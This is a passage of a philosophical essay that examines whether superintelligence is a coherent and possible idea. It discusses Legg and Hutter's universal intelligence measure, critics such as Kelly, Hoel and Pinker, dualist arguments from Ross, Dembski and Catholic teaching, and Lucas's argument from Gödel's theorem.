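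In their framework, an environment repeatedly sends an agent an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds each time with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change strategy.

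The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent. Mathematically, it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. It could describe a program or a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment, such as the coin game. It is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far.
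- E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets. Every extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million.
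- Σ means that we multiply each environment's weight by the agent's expected reward there and add up the results.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the total, which can't be more than 1.

The weights are based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four terms, and 58 for the fifth. Legg and Hutter think 10 is the intelligent answer because the rule behind it is simpler, and they want their measure to reward agents that reason this way.

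The measure produces some sensible rankings. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, scores very low because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps statistics on which actions have led to reward scores higher, since it can learn a little in almost any environment. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, scores highest. It considers every computable environment it might be in, weighs each by its simplicity and its fit with experience, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward.

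So at least one precise sense of "more intelligent than" applies to every possible agent, human or artificial, and in that sense it is meaningful to claim that a machine could be more intelligent than a human. Legg and Hutter don't claim to know how high humans would score. Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and critic of the idea of superintelligence, suspects in The Intrinsic Perspective that every human would score low, because people are terrible at most possible problems, such as finding two pixels of the same colour on a television screen. If he is right, a machine could beat us on this measure by excelling at problems that nobody cares about, and still be very bad at diplomacy. A high Υ doesn't make an agent superintelligent in the sense of outperforming people at virtually everything people do.

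Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K. If one could, you could write a short program that goes through strings of symbols in order, computes K for each, and prints the first one whose K is more than a million bits. Your program would be far shorter than a million bits, yet it would print a string that no program so short can print, which is a contradiction.

Legg and Hutter regard this as a drawback for testing intelligence but not for defining it. They suggest estimating an agent's score by trying it in a large random sample of environments and using a different measure of complexity that also takes account of running time.

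AIXI isn't computable either. If an ordinary computer can simulate any finite physical system, as the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis implies, then no physical device could behave as AIXI does in every environment. So, like the faster-than-light ship, the most intelligent agent on Legg and Hutter's scale has an exact and coherent definition but is probably physically impossible. This doesn't rule out agents that score between us and AIXI, and Legg and Hutter knew of no result that limits how high a computable agent can score. But their definition alone could not show whether such agents are physically possible.

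Legg and Hutter accept that a giant look-up table like Block's could score highly, and they don't mind, because they care only about whether a system works. They reply to Searle in a similar way. If understanding improves performance in some environment, their measure, Υ, already reflects that improvement. If understanding never affects performance, it is irrelevant to their purpose, which is to build powerful and flexible machines.

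A more serious problem is that the weights are partly arbitrary. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on which universal Turing machine one uses as a reference. Legg and Hutter concede that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent, though they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines. Others object to the use of Occam's razor itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, rejects it as a motivation for the measure.

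Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. If one agent collects more reward than another in every environment, its total is higher for any positive weights. This also helps answer critics who think no single scale of intelligence exists.

### Kelly on the many dimensions of intelligence

One of these critics is Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, who argues in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that intelligence "is not a single dimension" and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. He asks us to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a gorilla, a parrot, an octopus and a squirrel. Nobody knows how to do it, and he thinks that's because no such ranking exists. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is dim in other ways. Similarly, a pocket calculator is very good at arithmetic but can't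 do anything else.

Kelly is right that many pairs of minds have no clear ranking. Suppose we score the best human performance and a machine on three abilities, from 0 to 100:

| Ability | Best human | Machine | Improved machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Diplomacy | 70 | 40 | 80 |
| Memory | 50 | 95 | 95 |

Whether the machine in the middle column is more intelligent than the human depends on how the three abilities are weighted. If they count equally, the machine scores higher, with 75 to the human's 60. If diplomacy counts for 80% of the total and the others for 10% each, the human scores higher, with 67 to the machine's 50.5. Neither set of weights is obviously correct, and Kelly could reasonably say that the question has no answer.

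But if the machine's diplomacy improves from 40 to 80, it beats the human on every ability, so it scores higher overall no matter how the abilities are weighted. Even someone who thinks there is no such thing as overall intelligence can agree that the machine is better at everything on the list. The definition of superintelligence requires roughly this, so nobody has to add up the scores to apply it.

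The word "far" is harder to handle. The table shows that the improved machine is better at diplomacy, but whether 80 is far better than 70 depends on what the points mean. Chalmers notices a version of this problem in his own argument. For almost any measure on which intelligence explodes, there is a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it doesn't. He responds by considering only measures that fit our intuitive judgements reasonably well. We can also compare performances directly. If the best human mathematicians need ten years for a proof and a machine finds it in a minute, the gap is large on any sensible scale. "Far" has borderline cases, as "tall" does, but a word can be vague and still clearly apply to some things.

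The philosopher Daniel Dennett worried that any measure people devise will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something that humans care about. The reply works well here, because superintelligence is defined by comparison with human performance.

Kelly also claims that "no one entity will do all we do better". He compares minds with machines. Machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, but after 200 years of industry no single machine beats an average human at every physical task. He thinks engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind that did everything would do each task less well than a specialist.

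This claim is much more interesting than the claim about meaning, and the two are inconsistent. It can be true that no entity will ever do everything better than we do only if "an entity that does everything better than we do" means something. Kelly also suggests that limits and costs will prevent superintelligence from existing, but that argument too presupposes that the term makes sense.

Hoel, who thinks Kelly's points mostly follow from an evolutionary view of intelligence, is clearer about this. He says a superintelligence is definable but not possible. He compares it to a "superorganism" that is fitter in every environment than any existing organism is in its own. Such a creature would have to withstand heat better than the bacteria at deep-sea vents and hunt better than a pack of orcas, and he thinks none could exist.

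Hoel supports the comparison with the No Free Lunch theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready. They proved that if an algorithm does better than average on one class of problems, it must do correspondingly worse on the rest. The proof gives equal weight to all possible problems, including countless ones with no pattern. Legg and Hutter point out that it therefore doesn't apply to their measure, which gives simple environments more weight. Hoel concedes that the theorems are limited by their assumptions and relies on a looser principle that every improvement makes something else worse.

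A reader of his essay made the good point that humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. Trade-offs must start somewhere, but nothing in Hoel's principle implies that they start at the human level. The reader added that software can reorganise itself for the task in hand, whereas an orca can't turn into a bacterium when the water gets hot. In a note since added to the essay, Hoel still thinks true superintelligence is impossible, but he acknowledges that single AI systems now do well at many tasks, and he expects AI to match humans' general abilities in his lifetime.

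### The exchange between Pinker and Aaronson

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had a similar argument in 2022. Pinker defends IQ tests as a way of comparing people, so a reader asked why intelligence in that sense couldn't extend far beyond the human range. Aaronson's blog post *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* contains Pinker's answer and Aaronson's reply.

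Pinker said that general intelligence, the factor that IQ tests measure, is only a statistical summary of how people's test scores correlate. He compared it to an overall score in the pentathlon. Good swimmers also tend to be good fencers, but the total doesn't explain how bodies work, and imagining a "superathlete" doesn't help anyone train. And if superintelligence meant extremely high scores on the parts of an IQ test, it would have arrived in the 1970s, when simple programs could already recall strings of digits far better than any person.

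This is a good argument against treating IQ as a quantity engineers can increase, but a weak one against the coherence of superintelligence. A pentathlon total may explain nothing about muscles, but it still makes sense to say that an athlete could beat the world record in all five events.

Pinker called superintelligence incoherent. He said that we can define it, just as we can define "miracle", "perpetual motion machine" or "square circle", but that defining it "does not make it coherent in the sense of being physically realizable". Aaronson objected that these examples are of different kinds. Unlike a square circle, a perpetual motion machine is a coherent idea because we would recognise one if we saw it, though physics presumably rules it out. He thought we would recognise a superintelligence too, for instance if its understanding exceeded the mathematician John von Neumann's by as much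 as his exceeded an average person's.

Pinker answered that "we'd recognise it if we saw it" is a poor test, since he could say the same of a square circle, which would have four equal perpendicular sides and all its points the same distance from the centre. Aaronson conceded that one could call the square circle a coherent concept that nothing can satisfy, for logical reasons. A better test is whether the description implies a contradiction. The description of a square circle does, because the corners of a square are further from its centre than the middles of its sides. Neither Pinker nor Kelly derives a contradiction from the idea of a system that far outperforms people.

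Pinker then clarified that he meant superintelligence is like Superman's powers, which combine flight, X-ray vision and great strength only because someone imagined them together, and that nothing in nature has the whole bundle. Aaronson replied that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have said the same about a device for talking to friends, playing music, reading books and doing difficult calculations. Those abilities seemed to have nothing in common until somebody invented the general-purpose computer. The example shows that a bundle of abilities can look arbitrary and still be achievable, but not that the abilities we call intelligence will turn out to go together in a machine.

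By the end, Pinker was making a claim about what people will build. He compared superintelligence to the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners predicted decades ago, which he said were physically possible but formidably difficult and of doubtful benefit. Aaronson saw no reason in logic or physics why superintelligence couldn't exist, and treated the remaining questions as ones of technology and biology. Their remaining disagreement was hardly about the meaning of "superintelligence".

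### Chalmers's version without intelligence

Chalmers restated his argument without the concept of intelligence because of the worry about a single scale. The new version uses two capacities, G and H. G has to be self-amplifying, meaning that a system with more G is proportionately better at creating systems that have G. H is a capacity we care about, and it has to increase when G increases enough. In his example, G is programming ability and H is a specific reasoning ability.

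Suppose that people can create a system with 1.1 times their own programming ability, and that greater programming ability always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to create programmers. Then the first system can create one with at least 1.1 times its own ability, and so on. After *n* generations, programming ability is at least 1.1ⁿ times the human level, so it passes 100 times by the 49th generation. If a hundredfold increase in reasoning ability requires a thousandfold increase in programming ability, it takes 73 generations.

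This version avoids Kelly's objection, because nobody has to define intelligence or compare minds overall. But it depends on many questionable factual claims. A system with 100 times our programming ability is a superintelligence only if it is also far better than us at diplomacy, biology and nearly everything else, and someone has to show that each of these abilities increases along with programming. Chalmers calls the extent of such correlations "a substantive open question", and finds a link more plausible for science than for happiness. He adds that it would be enough if great programmers could create other systems with the ability in question.

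None of those correlations is true by definition, and neither is the assumption that programming ability amplifies itself. So the restated argument is no longer open to the charge that it is meaningless, but it more obviously depends on facts about the world.

### Whether speed counts

Even people who define intelligence by performance disagree about whether greater speed counts as greater intelligence. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a kind of superintelligence that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. He imagines that an emulated brain running 10,000 times faster than a biological one could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. On Chalmers's scale, the same emulation is as intelligent as the person it copies.

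Legg and Hutter's measure mostly supports Chalmers. Their agents and the environment take untimed turns, so an agent that thinks for a century before each move scores the same as one that makes the same moves instantly. Legg and Hutter argue that efficiency doesn't belong in the definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. The measure does reward agents that learn from fewer observations, but that is separate from how fast they compute.

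On the other side, many ordinary tests of intelligence have a time limit. Without one, a very stupid procedure could solve many problems by trying every possible answer. Several definitions that Legg and Hutter collected mention limits on time or speed, including ones from the inventor Ray Kurzweil and from the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Real problems also nearly always have a deadline, as when a general has to finish a plan before the battle.

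Both uses of the word are reasonable, and most of this disagreement is verbal. But the choice affects how much someone defending the possibility of superintelligence has to prove. If speed counts, a human-level emulation on fast enough hardware would qualify, at least for tasks where time matters. The case for superintelligence would then be nearly as strong as the case for human-level AI, since it adds only a premise about how fast hardware can run. If speed doesn't count, the defender also has to show that some possible system thinks better than we could with any amount of time.

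## The view that human thought is not wholly physical

The argument from physics assumes that physical laws determine how a brain changes from one moment to the next. Some people who deny that superintelligence is possible reject this assumption because they think part of human thought isn't physical. Under a functional definition of superintelligence, though, a non-physical mind is an obstacle only if it lets people do things that no machine could do. Some of the best arguments for a non-physical mind don't show whether it does.

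### Ross's argument from formal thinking

Many arguments for a non-physical mind start with consciousness. The philosopher James Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, started with arithmetic and logic instead. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some thinking is determinate. When you add two numbers, you are definitely adding, and not carrying out some other operation that conflicts with addition.
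2. No physical process is determinate in this way.
3. So some thinking is not wholly physical.

The view that human thought is not wholly physical still allows the brain a role in thinking. Ross accepts that human thought may need a physical medium, much as a gesture needs a bodily movement, but he denies that a thought consists only of brain activity.

Ross uses valid reasoning to argue that some thinking is determinate. Suppose you know that the match is off if it's raining, and that it's raining, and you conclude that the match is off. Your reasoning is valid because no argument of that form leads from true premises to a false conclusion. If there were no fact about whether you used this form or a different, unreliable one, there would be no fact about whether your reasoning was valid. Similarly, if you really add 11 and 11, you are doing something that would have given 44 if the numbers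 had been 22 and 22. You can also make a mistake when adding, but that is still different from guessing.

The premise about physical processes relies on an example that Kripke published in 1982. He defined an operation called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum of two numbers if both are less than 57, and gives 5 otherwise.

| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 and 30 | 50 | 50 |
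| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 57 and 1 | 58 | 5 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Suppose nobody has ever entered a number above 56 into a certain calculator. Every answer it has displayed fits quus as well as plus. If you enter 68 and 57 and it displays 125, you can rule out quus, but not a similar operation that departs from addition at a million, or at a number so long that the calculator would wear out before anyone finished typing it. Ross gives a variant that departs from addition only at 10⁴⁰ years, which is beyond the conjectured life of the universe. Even running the calculator forever wouldn't show which operation it performs, because two operations can agree on infinitely many pairs of numbers, such as all pairs of even numbers, and still differ on others.

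Ross reads Kripke as drawing the sceptical conclusion that there is no fact about which operation the machine carries out. Ross thinks it follows that the machine isn't adding at all, since nothing counts as adding unless it is definitely adding. He says the machine "adds the way puppets walk". People do add, so he concludes that they are more than physical objects.

He argues that functionalism doesn't avoid the problem. Functionalists identify a thought with a role that brain states play, which a silicon chip could also play. But the same sequence of physical states fits many incompatible functions, just as many curves pass through the same finite set of points.

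One could object that people don't really add either, but only approximate addition, as a drawn triangle approximates a perfect one. Ross replies that this is very hard to accept, because it would mean that nobody has ever done any logic or pure mathematics. He also thinks the objection is self-defeating, because saying that people only approximate addition requires a definite idea of addition, and having that idea is already determinate thinking.

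Edward Feser, a philosopher in the tradition of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, has developed the argument and defended it against objections from several philosophers, including Robert Pasnau and Paul Churchland.

### How far Ross's argument reaches

Ross's premise about physical processes is the easier one to doubt. The calculator's wiring and the laws of physics determine what it would display if someone entered 68 and 57, even if nobody ever does. This objection covers only numbers the calculator can handle, and no calculator could handle two numbers with a trillion trillion digits each. But no person could add those numbers either, and Ross regards limits of memory and lifespan as accidental to what a person does in adding. A critic can ask why the calculator's limits aren't also accidental to what it does. Ross could reply that only the designer's intentions make them accidental, and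 that those intentions aren't a physical feature of the calculator. In the human case, he relies on our certainty that we add.

It's also unclear how an immaterial intellect could make it true that I mean plus and not quus, if nothing about my brain does. Kripke considered the suggestion that meaning addition is a basic mental state unlike any other, and thought it desperate because it leaves the nature of that state a mystery. Ross admits that no known science could explain how we come to think about a shape apart from any particular thing that has it. He can fairly say that he only has to show that nothing physical will do, but an argument by elimination is weaker when the remaining candidate is no easier to understand than the ones ruled out.

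Even if Ross's argument succeeds, it shows only that machines don't think. Ross explicitly says they can still get the results that thinking gets, "perhaps even more reliably than we do". He compares them to flight simulators, which train pilots even though nobody in one is actually flying. By the same reasoning, a machine could use simulated chemistry and simulated logic to design a vaccine that works. So someone can accept Ross's whole argument and still believe superintelligence is possible, as long as they define it by performance.

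Ross suggests one way in which people might outdo any machine. A physical object has only finitely many states, so if each act of understanding were a state of the brain, or a function among its states, there would be infinitely many mathematical theorems we couldn't understand. He thinks people could in principle understand every theorem, setting aside accidents such as how intelligent they are. But those accidents determine what anyone achieves. No mathematician lives long enough to understand more than a finite number of theorems, and a machine that could handle a thousand times as many would do better on any test.

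### Dembski's case that the mind is not a mechanism

To rule out superintelligence, a non-physicalist has to claim that the non-physical part of the mind affects performance. William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher known for defending intelligent design, makes this claim in *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction*. He argues that AGI is "inherently unattainable" because the human mind is not a mechanism, and he regards the hope for it as a kind of idolatry. He accepts that artificial intelligence, unlike a faster-than-light ship, breaks no physical law, so he looks for reasons beyond physics.

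One of Dembski's reasons comes from Descartes, who wrote in 1637 that reason is a universal instrument that can deal with any situation, while a machine needs a specific arrangement of parts for each action. Dembski thinks this is still true, because chess programs only play chess, and combining one with a program for another game doesn't produce something that can learn every game. He thinks the same of the language models of about 2024, whose skill with words he considers another specialized skill.

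Descartes was right about the machines of his time, but he had never seen a programmable one. Turing's universal machine has a single fixed arrangement of parts and can carry out any program. This removes Descartes's reason for thinking that no program for general intelligence could exist, though it doesn't prove that one does. Dembski's examples are also out of date, since a single model can now write software, work through mathematical problems and interpret photographs.

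Dembski also compares how much language people and machines need to learn from. A child who heard 200 words a minute, day and night, would have heard about a billion by the age of ten, while language models train on at least hundreds of billions. He reasonably concludes that the models don't learn as we do. But whether a system is superintelligent depends on how well it performs, regardless of how much training data it needed.

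Dembski's most unusual argument is what he calls the oracle problem. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary black box that supplies a program with answers from outside. Dembski claims that language models need people as oracles, because without fresh human input they would keep rehashing what they already contain. As evidence he cites *The Curse of Recursion*, which found that models degrade when they train on text that other models produced.

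Dembski thinks that people need oracles too, and that ours aren't physical. He takes seriously the testimony of thinkers who felt that their ideas came from elsewhere. The mathematician Henri Poincaré, for example, struggled for weeks with a class of functions and then left on a geological excursion. As he stepped onto an omnibus, he suddenly saw that the transformations he had used to define the functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He hadn't been thinking about the problem.

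This story also fits the view that Poincaré's brain had kept working on the problem without his noticing. Dembski anticipates this objection and replies that the experience didn't seem that way to people like Poincaré. But there is no reason to expect unconscious work to feel like work. Poincaré's insight came after weeks of effort on the same subject, as one would expect if his brain had produced it.

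Dembski's claims about machines are also weaker than he suggests. He says that a neural network can't produce anything fundamentally new because its outputs all lie in a space with a fixed, finite number of dimensions. But every English book is written with the same few dozen letters and punctuation marks, and some have contained new ideas. Language models may well need outside information, but it doesn't have to come from a human mind. A machine can get it by running an experiment or checking a proof. AlphaZero improved by playing against itself, though Dembski replies that self-play works only where a computer can represent the task neatly and tell good results from bad. That does limit the method, but much of mathematics and programming meets those conditions, as do games.

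His remaining arguments are about consciousness. He asks where awareness could be in a machine that only reads and writes zeros and ones, and he imagines a vast number of people carrying out a program by opening and closing doors. It seems absurd that the doors could enjoy a glass of wine, but a functional definition requires only that the system produce the right answers, however slowly.

### Catholic teaching on artificial intelligence

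The Catholic Church holds that human beings have a spiritual soul, and it has recently published two major documents about AI. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note from its departments for doctrine and for culture, opens by saying that Christian tradition regards intelligence as a gift and as an essential part of how God created humans "in the image of God". According to a summary by OLA Ireland, a congregation of missionary sisters, the note distinguishes AI from human cognition, saying that AI can produce human-like outputs but lacks consciousness, moral judgement and depth of relationship.

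A later passage of the note, which appears in Inside the Vatican's *Letter #20, 2025, Monday, February 3* (2025), describes AI as "a creation of human hands" to which people must never ascribe undue worth. It supports this with a verse from the Book of Wisdom, according to which the maker of an idol is better than the thing he worships because he has life and the idol never had it.

Pope Leo XIV made AI a central subject of his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*. He dated it 15 May 2026 and released it ten days later (Catholic Culture, *Pope Leo issues 1st encyclical*, 2026). The Pope asks people to abandon "yet another Tower of Babel" and work together for the common good. He describes a magnificent humanity that "no machine will ever be able to replace in its splendour" (LaPresse, 2026). He says that AI can imitate people but has no moral conscience or empathy, and that humanity, wounded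 but magnificent, must not be replaced or surpassed, according to *XIV. Leó pápa a mesterséges intelligenciáról* on the Hungarian news site Gondola.

These are mostly claims about what human beings are and what they are worth. A machine without a conscience could still be far better than any human at chemistry or military strategy, and a person could be worse than it at everything and keep the same dignity. The Pope's statement that humanity must not be surpassed is a moral one, and people don't usually forbid what they think is impossible. So a Catholic can accept all of these claims and still believe that superintelligence is possible, or even fear that someone will build it.

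### The causal closure of physics

The main argument against a non-physical mind that changes what people do is about causes:

1. Every physical event has physical causes that are enough to bring it about, or at least to settle how likely it was.
2. Decisions cause physical events, such as movements of the arm.
3. These movements don't routinely have two separate causes, each of which would have been enough alone.
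4. So decisions are physical.

Philosophers call the first premise the causal closure of physics. Suppose you decide to pick up a cup. The muscles in your arm contract because nerves release a chemical onto them. The nerves release it because charged atoms have moved across their membranes in response to signals from other nerve cells, and so on back into the brain. If a non-physical decision affected your movement, some atoms somewhere in this chain moved in a way that the physical forces on them don't account for.

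The evidence for closure comes from physiology. Scientists in the nineteenth century could still reasonably suppose that living bodies involve special vital or mental forces. Since then, researchers have studied nerve cells in great detail and found chemistry and electricity, but no sign of an extra force. This is good evidence but not proof, because nobody has tracked every atom in a living brain as a person makes a decision.

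A dualist can reply that closure isn't itself a law of physics. The law of conservation of energy, for instance, applies to isolated systems. If souls act on brains, then brains aren't isolated, and assuming that they are presupposes that souls don't act on them. This reply shows that interaction between soul and brain doesn't contradict physics, but it gives no reason to think that any takes place.

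Dembski argues that quantum mechanics can't rule out an input of information from beyond the physical world, because it gives only the probabilities of certain events. He compares a person to a radio, which plays a symphony that comes from somewhere else.

But the probabilities are themselves part of the physics. Suppose that quantum mechanics gives a certain brain cell a 50% chance of firing, and that you make a better decision if it fires. If a soul makes the cell fire 70% of the time when everything physical is the same, then quantum mechanics gives the wrong probability, and a sensitive enough experiment could detect the error. If the cell still fires 50% of the time, then a simulated brain that uses a random number to determine whether the cell fires would make the better decision just as often as you do. The soul might choose when the cell fires, but people still wouldn't perform better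 overall than the simulation.

Many believers in an immaterial intellect don't think of it as a pilot who steers the body from outside. Feser (2017) holds that the intellect survives death but can do little without a body, and he likens death to a "full body amputation". This view is quite different from Descartes's, but it raises the same question of whether the intellect sometimes makes the body move in ways that physical causes don't account for. If it does, closure is false, and one should in principle be able to find evidence of this. If it doesn't, physical processes account for everything that people write, build and say, and the immateriality of the intellect gives no reason to think that a machine couldn't do as well.

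The weaker kind of dualism accepts closure and says that only conscious experience is non-physical. Experience then seems to have no effect on what people do. On this view, when you burn your hand and shout, the nerve signals cause the shout and the pain adds nothing. Many people find this hard to believe, which is one attraction of the Cartesian view. But anyone who accepts that experience has no effects can no longer claim that a non-physical mind lets people outperform machines.

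### Turing's concession to telepathy

Telepathy would be a human ability that physics, as we know it, doesn't account for. Turing discussed it in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which, then answered a series of objections to the idea that machines can think. Most did not impress him much, but he called the objection from extrasensory perception "quite a strong one" and wrote that the statistical evidence for telepathy was "overwhelming".

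Turing imagined an interrogator who holds playing cards out of sight and asks for the suit of each. A telepathic person gets 130 right out of 400. The machine can only guess, and gets perhaps 104. Guessing should give about 100 and would reach 130 in fewer than one in a thousand such tests, so the interrogator can identify the person. To prevent this, Turing proposed putting the competitors in a "telepathy-proof room".

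The evidence for telepathy turned out to be bad. Some of the most celebrated results of the time came from the card-guessing experiments of Samuel Soal, a British mathematician, and in 1978 the researcher Betty Markwick showed that he had manipulated his data. But Turing was right to treat telepathy as a question that experiments could decide. Reliable telepathy would be a difference in performance between people and ordinary computers, and someone who denies superintelligence on dualist grounds needs such a difference.

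Even this wouldn't have ruled out every machine. Turing speculated that an interrogator with psychokinetic powers might influence the machine's random-number generator, so that the machine too guessed right more often than expected by chance. If minds could affect matter this way, engineers could try to use the effect.

### Whether dualism implies that machines can't match us

Chalmers doubts Cartesian dualism but doesn't treat it as refuted. He thinks it would block human-level AI only if nobody could imitate or recreate the non-physical processes. Even if consciousness helps produce behaviour, he sees little reason to think a machine couldn't imitate its contribution.

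Even if a soul affected behaviour, a program could replace it if the soul turned perceptions into decisions by regular rules that a computer could follow. A dualist might answer that what the soul does isn't computable. Lucas and Penrose have argued from Gödel's theorem that human thinking isn't computable either, although Penrose doesn't believe in souls.

A dualist could also think that a soul is indispensable but that a machine might have one. In *The AI Ensoulment Hypothesis*, the philosopher Brian Cutter argues for taking the possibility of machine souls seriously. He defines a soul as an immaterial entity, united to a physical system, that underlies capacities such as consciousness, thought and rational agency. If humans have souls and someone eventually builds AGI, which he defines purely by behaviour and function, he thinks we should be at least moderately confident that some AI systems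 will have souls. He would put the figure above about 25% if he had to name one. He doesn't think we should be much more confident than that, because so much about the conditions for having a soul is unknown.

One of his two arguments compares AI to aliens. Suppose we met creatures made of carbon-free green goo who used language, made art and ran complicated governments, and whose nervous systems worked roughly as ours do. If we have souls, it would be unreasonable to dismiss the idea that they do too. An AI organised like us would resemble us in much the same ways and would also differ from us in what it is made of, so it would also be unreasonable to dismiss the idea that it has a soul.

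Anyone who resists this has to name a feature that aliens have and the AI lacks, and give good reason to believe that nothing can have a soul without it. The obvious candidate is life, which followers of Aristotle would probably choose because they think of the soul as what makes a living body alive. They then have to say what life requires. If it requires growth and metabolism, an engineer could aim to build something that grows and metabolises, such as a brain and body assembled cell by cell.

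Cutter also argues that a soul may join any physical system that is fit to have one, meaning that it can cooperate with what a soul does. He thinks this fitness depends only on how the system behaves and is organised. A human body is fit to have a soul, so an AI that worked like a human body would be too. Cutter acknowledges that this principle is a conjecture. It roughly parallels Chalmers's view that consciousness is non-physical but that the laws of nature attach it to certain patterns of organisation, whatever the material.

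Cutter assumes that someone builds AGI, so he doesn't argue that souls would help anyone build it. But dualists who think that human-level performance requires a soul can adapt his reasoning. They already believe that a soul joins matter arranged as a human embryo or fetus, long before it can speak or count. Cutter points out that people routinely produce this arrangement through sex or IVF. A machine might likewise be unable to think until it received a soul, and might receive one because its makers had arranged its parts suitably. A dualist who rules this out needs a view about which arrangements of matter receive souls, and a reason to be confident in it.

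Turing made a similar point in reply to what he called the theological objection, which holds that thinking is a function of the immortal soul and that animals and machines cannot think because God has given souls only to humans. Turing answered that this seriously restricts God's power. He argued that God could give a soul to an elephant if he saw fit, though one might expect him to improve its brain at the same time, and that he could also give one to a machine. People who build such machines would be, in a line that Cutter quotes, "instruments of His will providing mansions for the souls that He creates", and would no more usurp God's power to create souls than parents do.

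Turing wasn't religious and didn't think much of theological arguments, but his reply works against anyone who believes that God gives each human a soul. They can say that God has chosen never to give souls to machines, but the impossibility would then come from God's decision and not from the nature of machines. To know that God has decided this, they would need something like revelation. The verse about idols describes lifeless statues, and it doesn't obviously cover every machine that could be built.

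### Angels and manufactured minds

Many religious traditions that teach that humans have souls also teach that angels exist. Thomas Aquinas held that angels have no bodies and understand things at once, without reasoning step by step, and he ranked the human intellect below all others. Ross, whose argument draws on Aristotle and Aquinas, mentions angels and God as immaterial beings that our intelligence can't directly reach.

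People who believe this think that intellects far above the human are real, so they have to accept that nothing about intelligence itself limits it to our level. They may still deny that anyone could manufacture such an intellect. Aquinas, for example, thought that only God could create an angel, and that even a human intellect comes directly from God and not from the parents.

The denial is easiest to understand as a claim about a being's rank rather than its performance. Dembski asks whether a created thing can exceed its creator in its "order of being". His example is the calculating machine that Blaise Pascal built in the seventeenth century. It may have been better than Pascal at some arithmetic, but nobody would say it was a higher kind of being. Someone could say the same of a machine that was better than Pascal at everything he did, including mathematics and theology, but that machine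 would still be a superintelligence in the functional sense.

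## The argument from Gödel that minds do what no computer can

Lucas used a theorem about arithmetic that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 to argue that people can do something no machine can. Penrose later used the same theorem to argue this too, but he still held that the mind is physical. If either is right, no program could do everything that a brain does, and the argument from physics fails.

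### Gödel's theorem

A formal system consists of axioms, which are starting assumptions, and rules for deriving further statements from them. The rules are so exact that a clerk could check a proof without understanding it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, the first theorem is that any consistent formal system containing a certain amount of arithmetic has statements that are neither provable nor disprovable in it. The theorem has three conditions, and it fails without any one of them:

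- The system must be consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from its axioms. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so in an inconsistent system every statement is provable, including the false ones.
- It must be effectively axiomatized, meaning that a step-by-step procedure can list its axioms. Otherwise one could take every truth of arithmetic as an axiom. Every truth would then be provable, but no procedure could list the axioms.
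- It must contain enough arithmetic, roughly the addition and multiplication of whole numbers. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger showed that a system for addition alone can settle every statement in its language.

Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, much as a computer stores text as numbers. Claims about what is provable in a system F then become claims about numbers, which one can write in F itself. He used this to construct a sentence, G, which amounts to the claim that G is not provable in F.

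Suppose someone found a proof of G in F. Checking a proof is a calculation, and F contains enough arithmetic to carry it out, so one could also prove in F that G is provable in F. But G is the claim that G is not provable in F, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, G is not provable in F, which makes G true.

Gödel's second theorem is that if F is consistent, nobody can prove in F that it is. Detlefsen (1998) explains in *Gödel's theorems* that the proof involves deriving "if F is consistent, then G" inside F. If the consistency of F were also provable in F, then G would be provable in F, which it isn't.

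These results apply to computers because a program that prints statements of arithmetic corresponds to a formal system whose theorems are the statements it would eventually print.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that Gödel's theorem proves that minds can't be explained as machines. His argument goes as follows:

1. A machine that fully models a human mind must be able to produce truths of arithmetic, because people can.
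2. A machine has a finite number of parts and works by definite rules, so what it can produce corresponds to the theorems of some formal system.
3. If that system is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine can't produce as true.
4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
5. So the person can do something that the machine can't, and the machine is not a full model of the person's mind.

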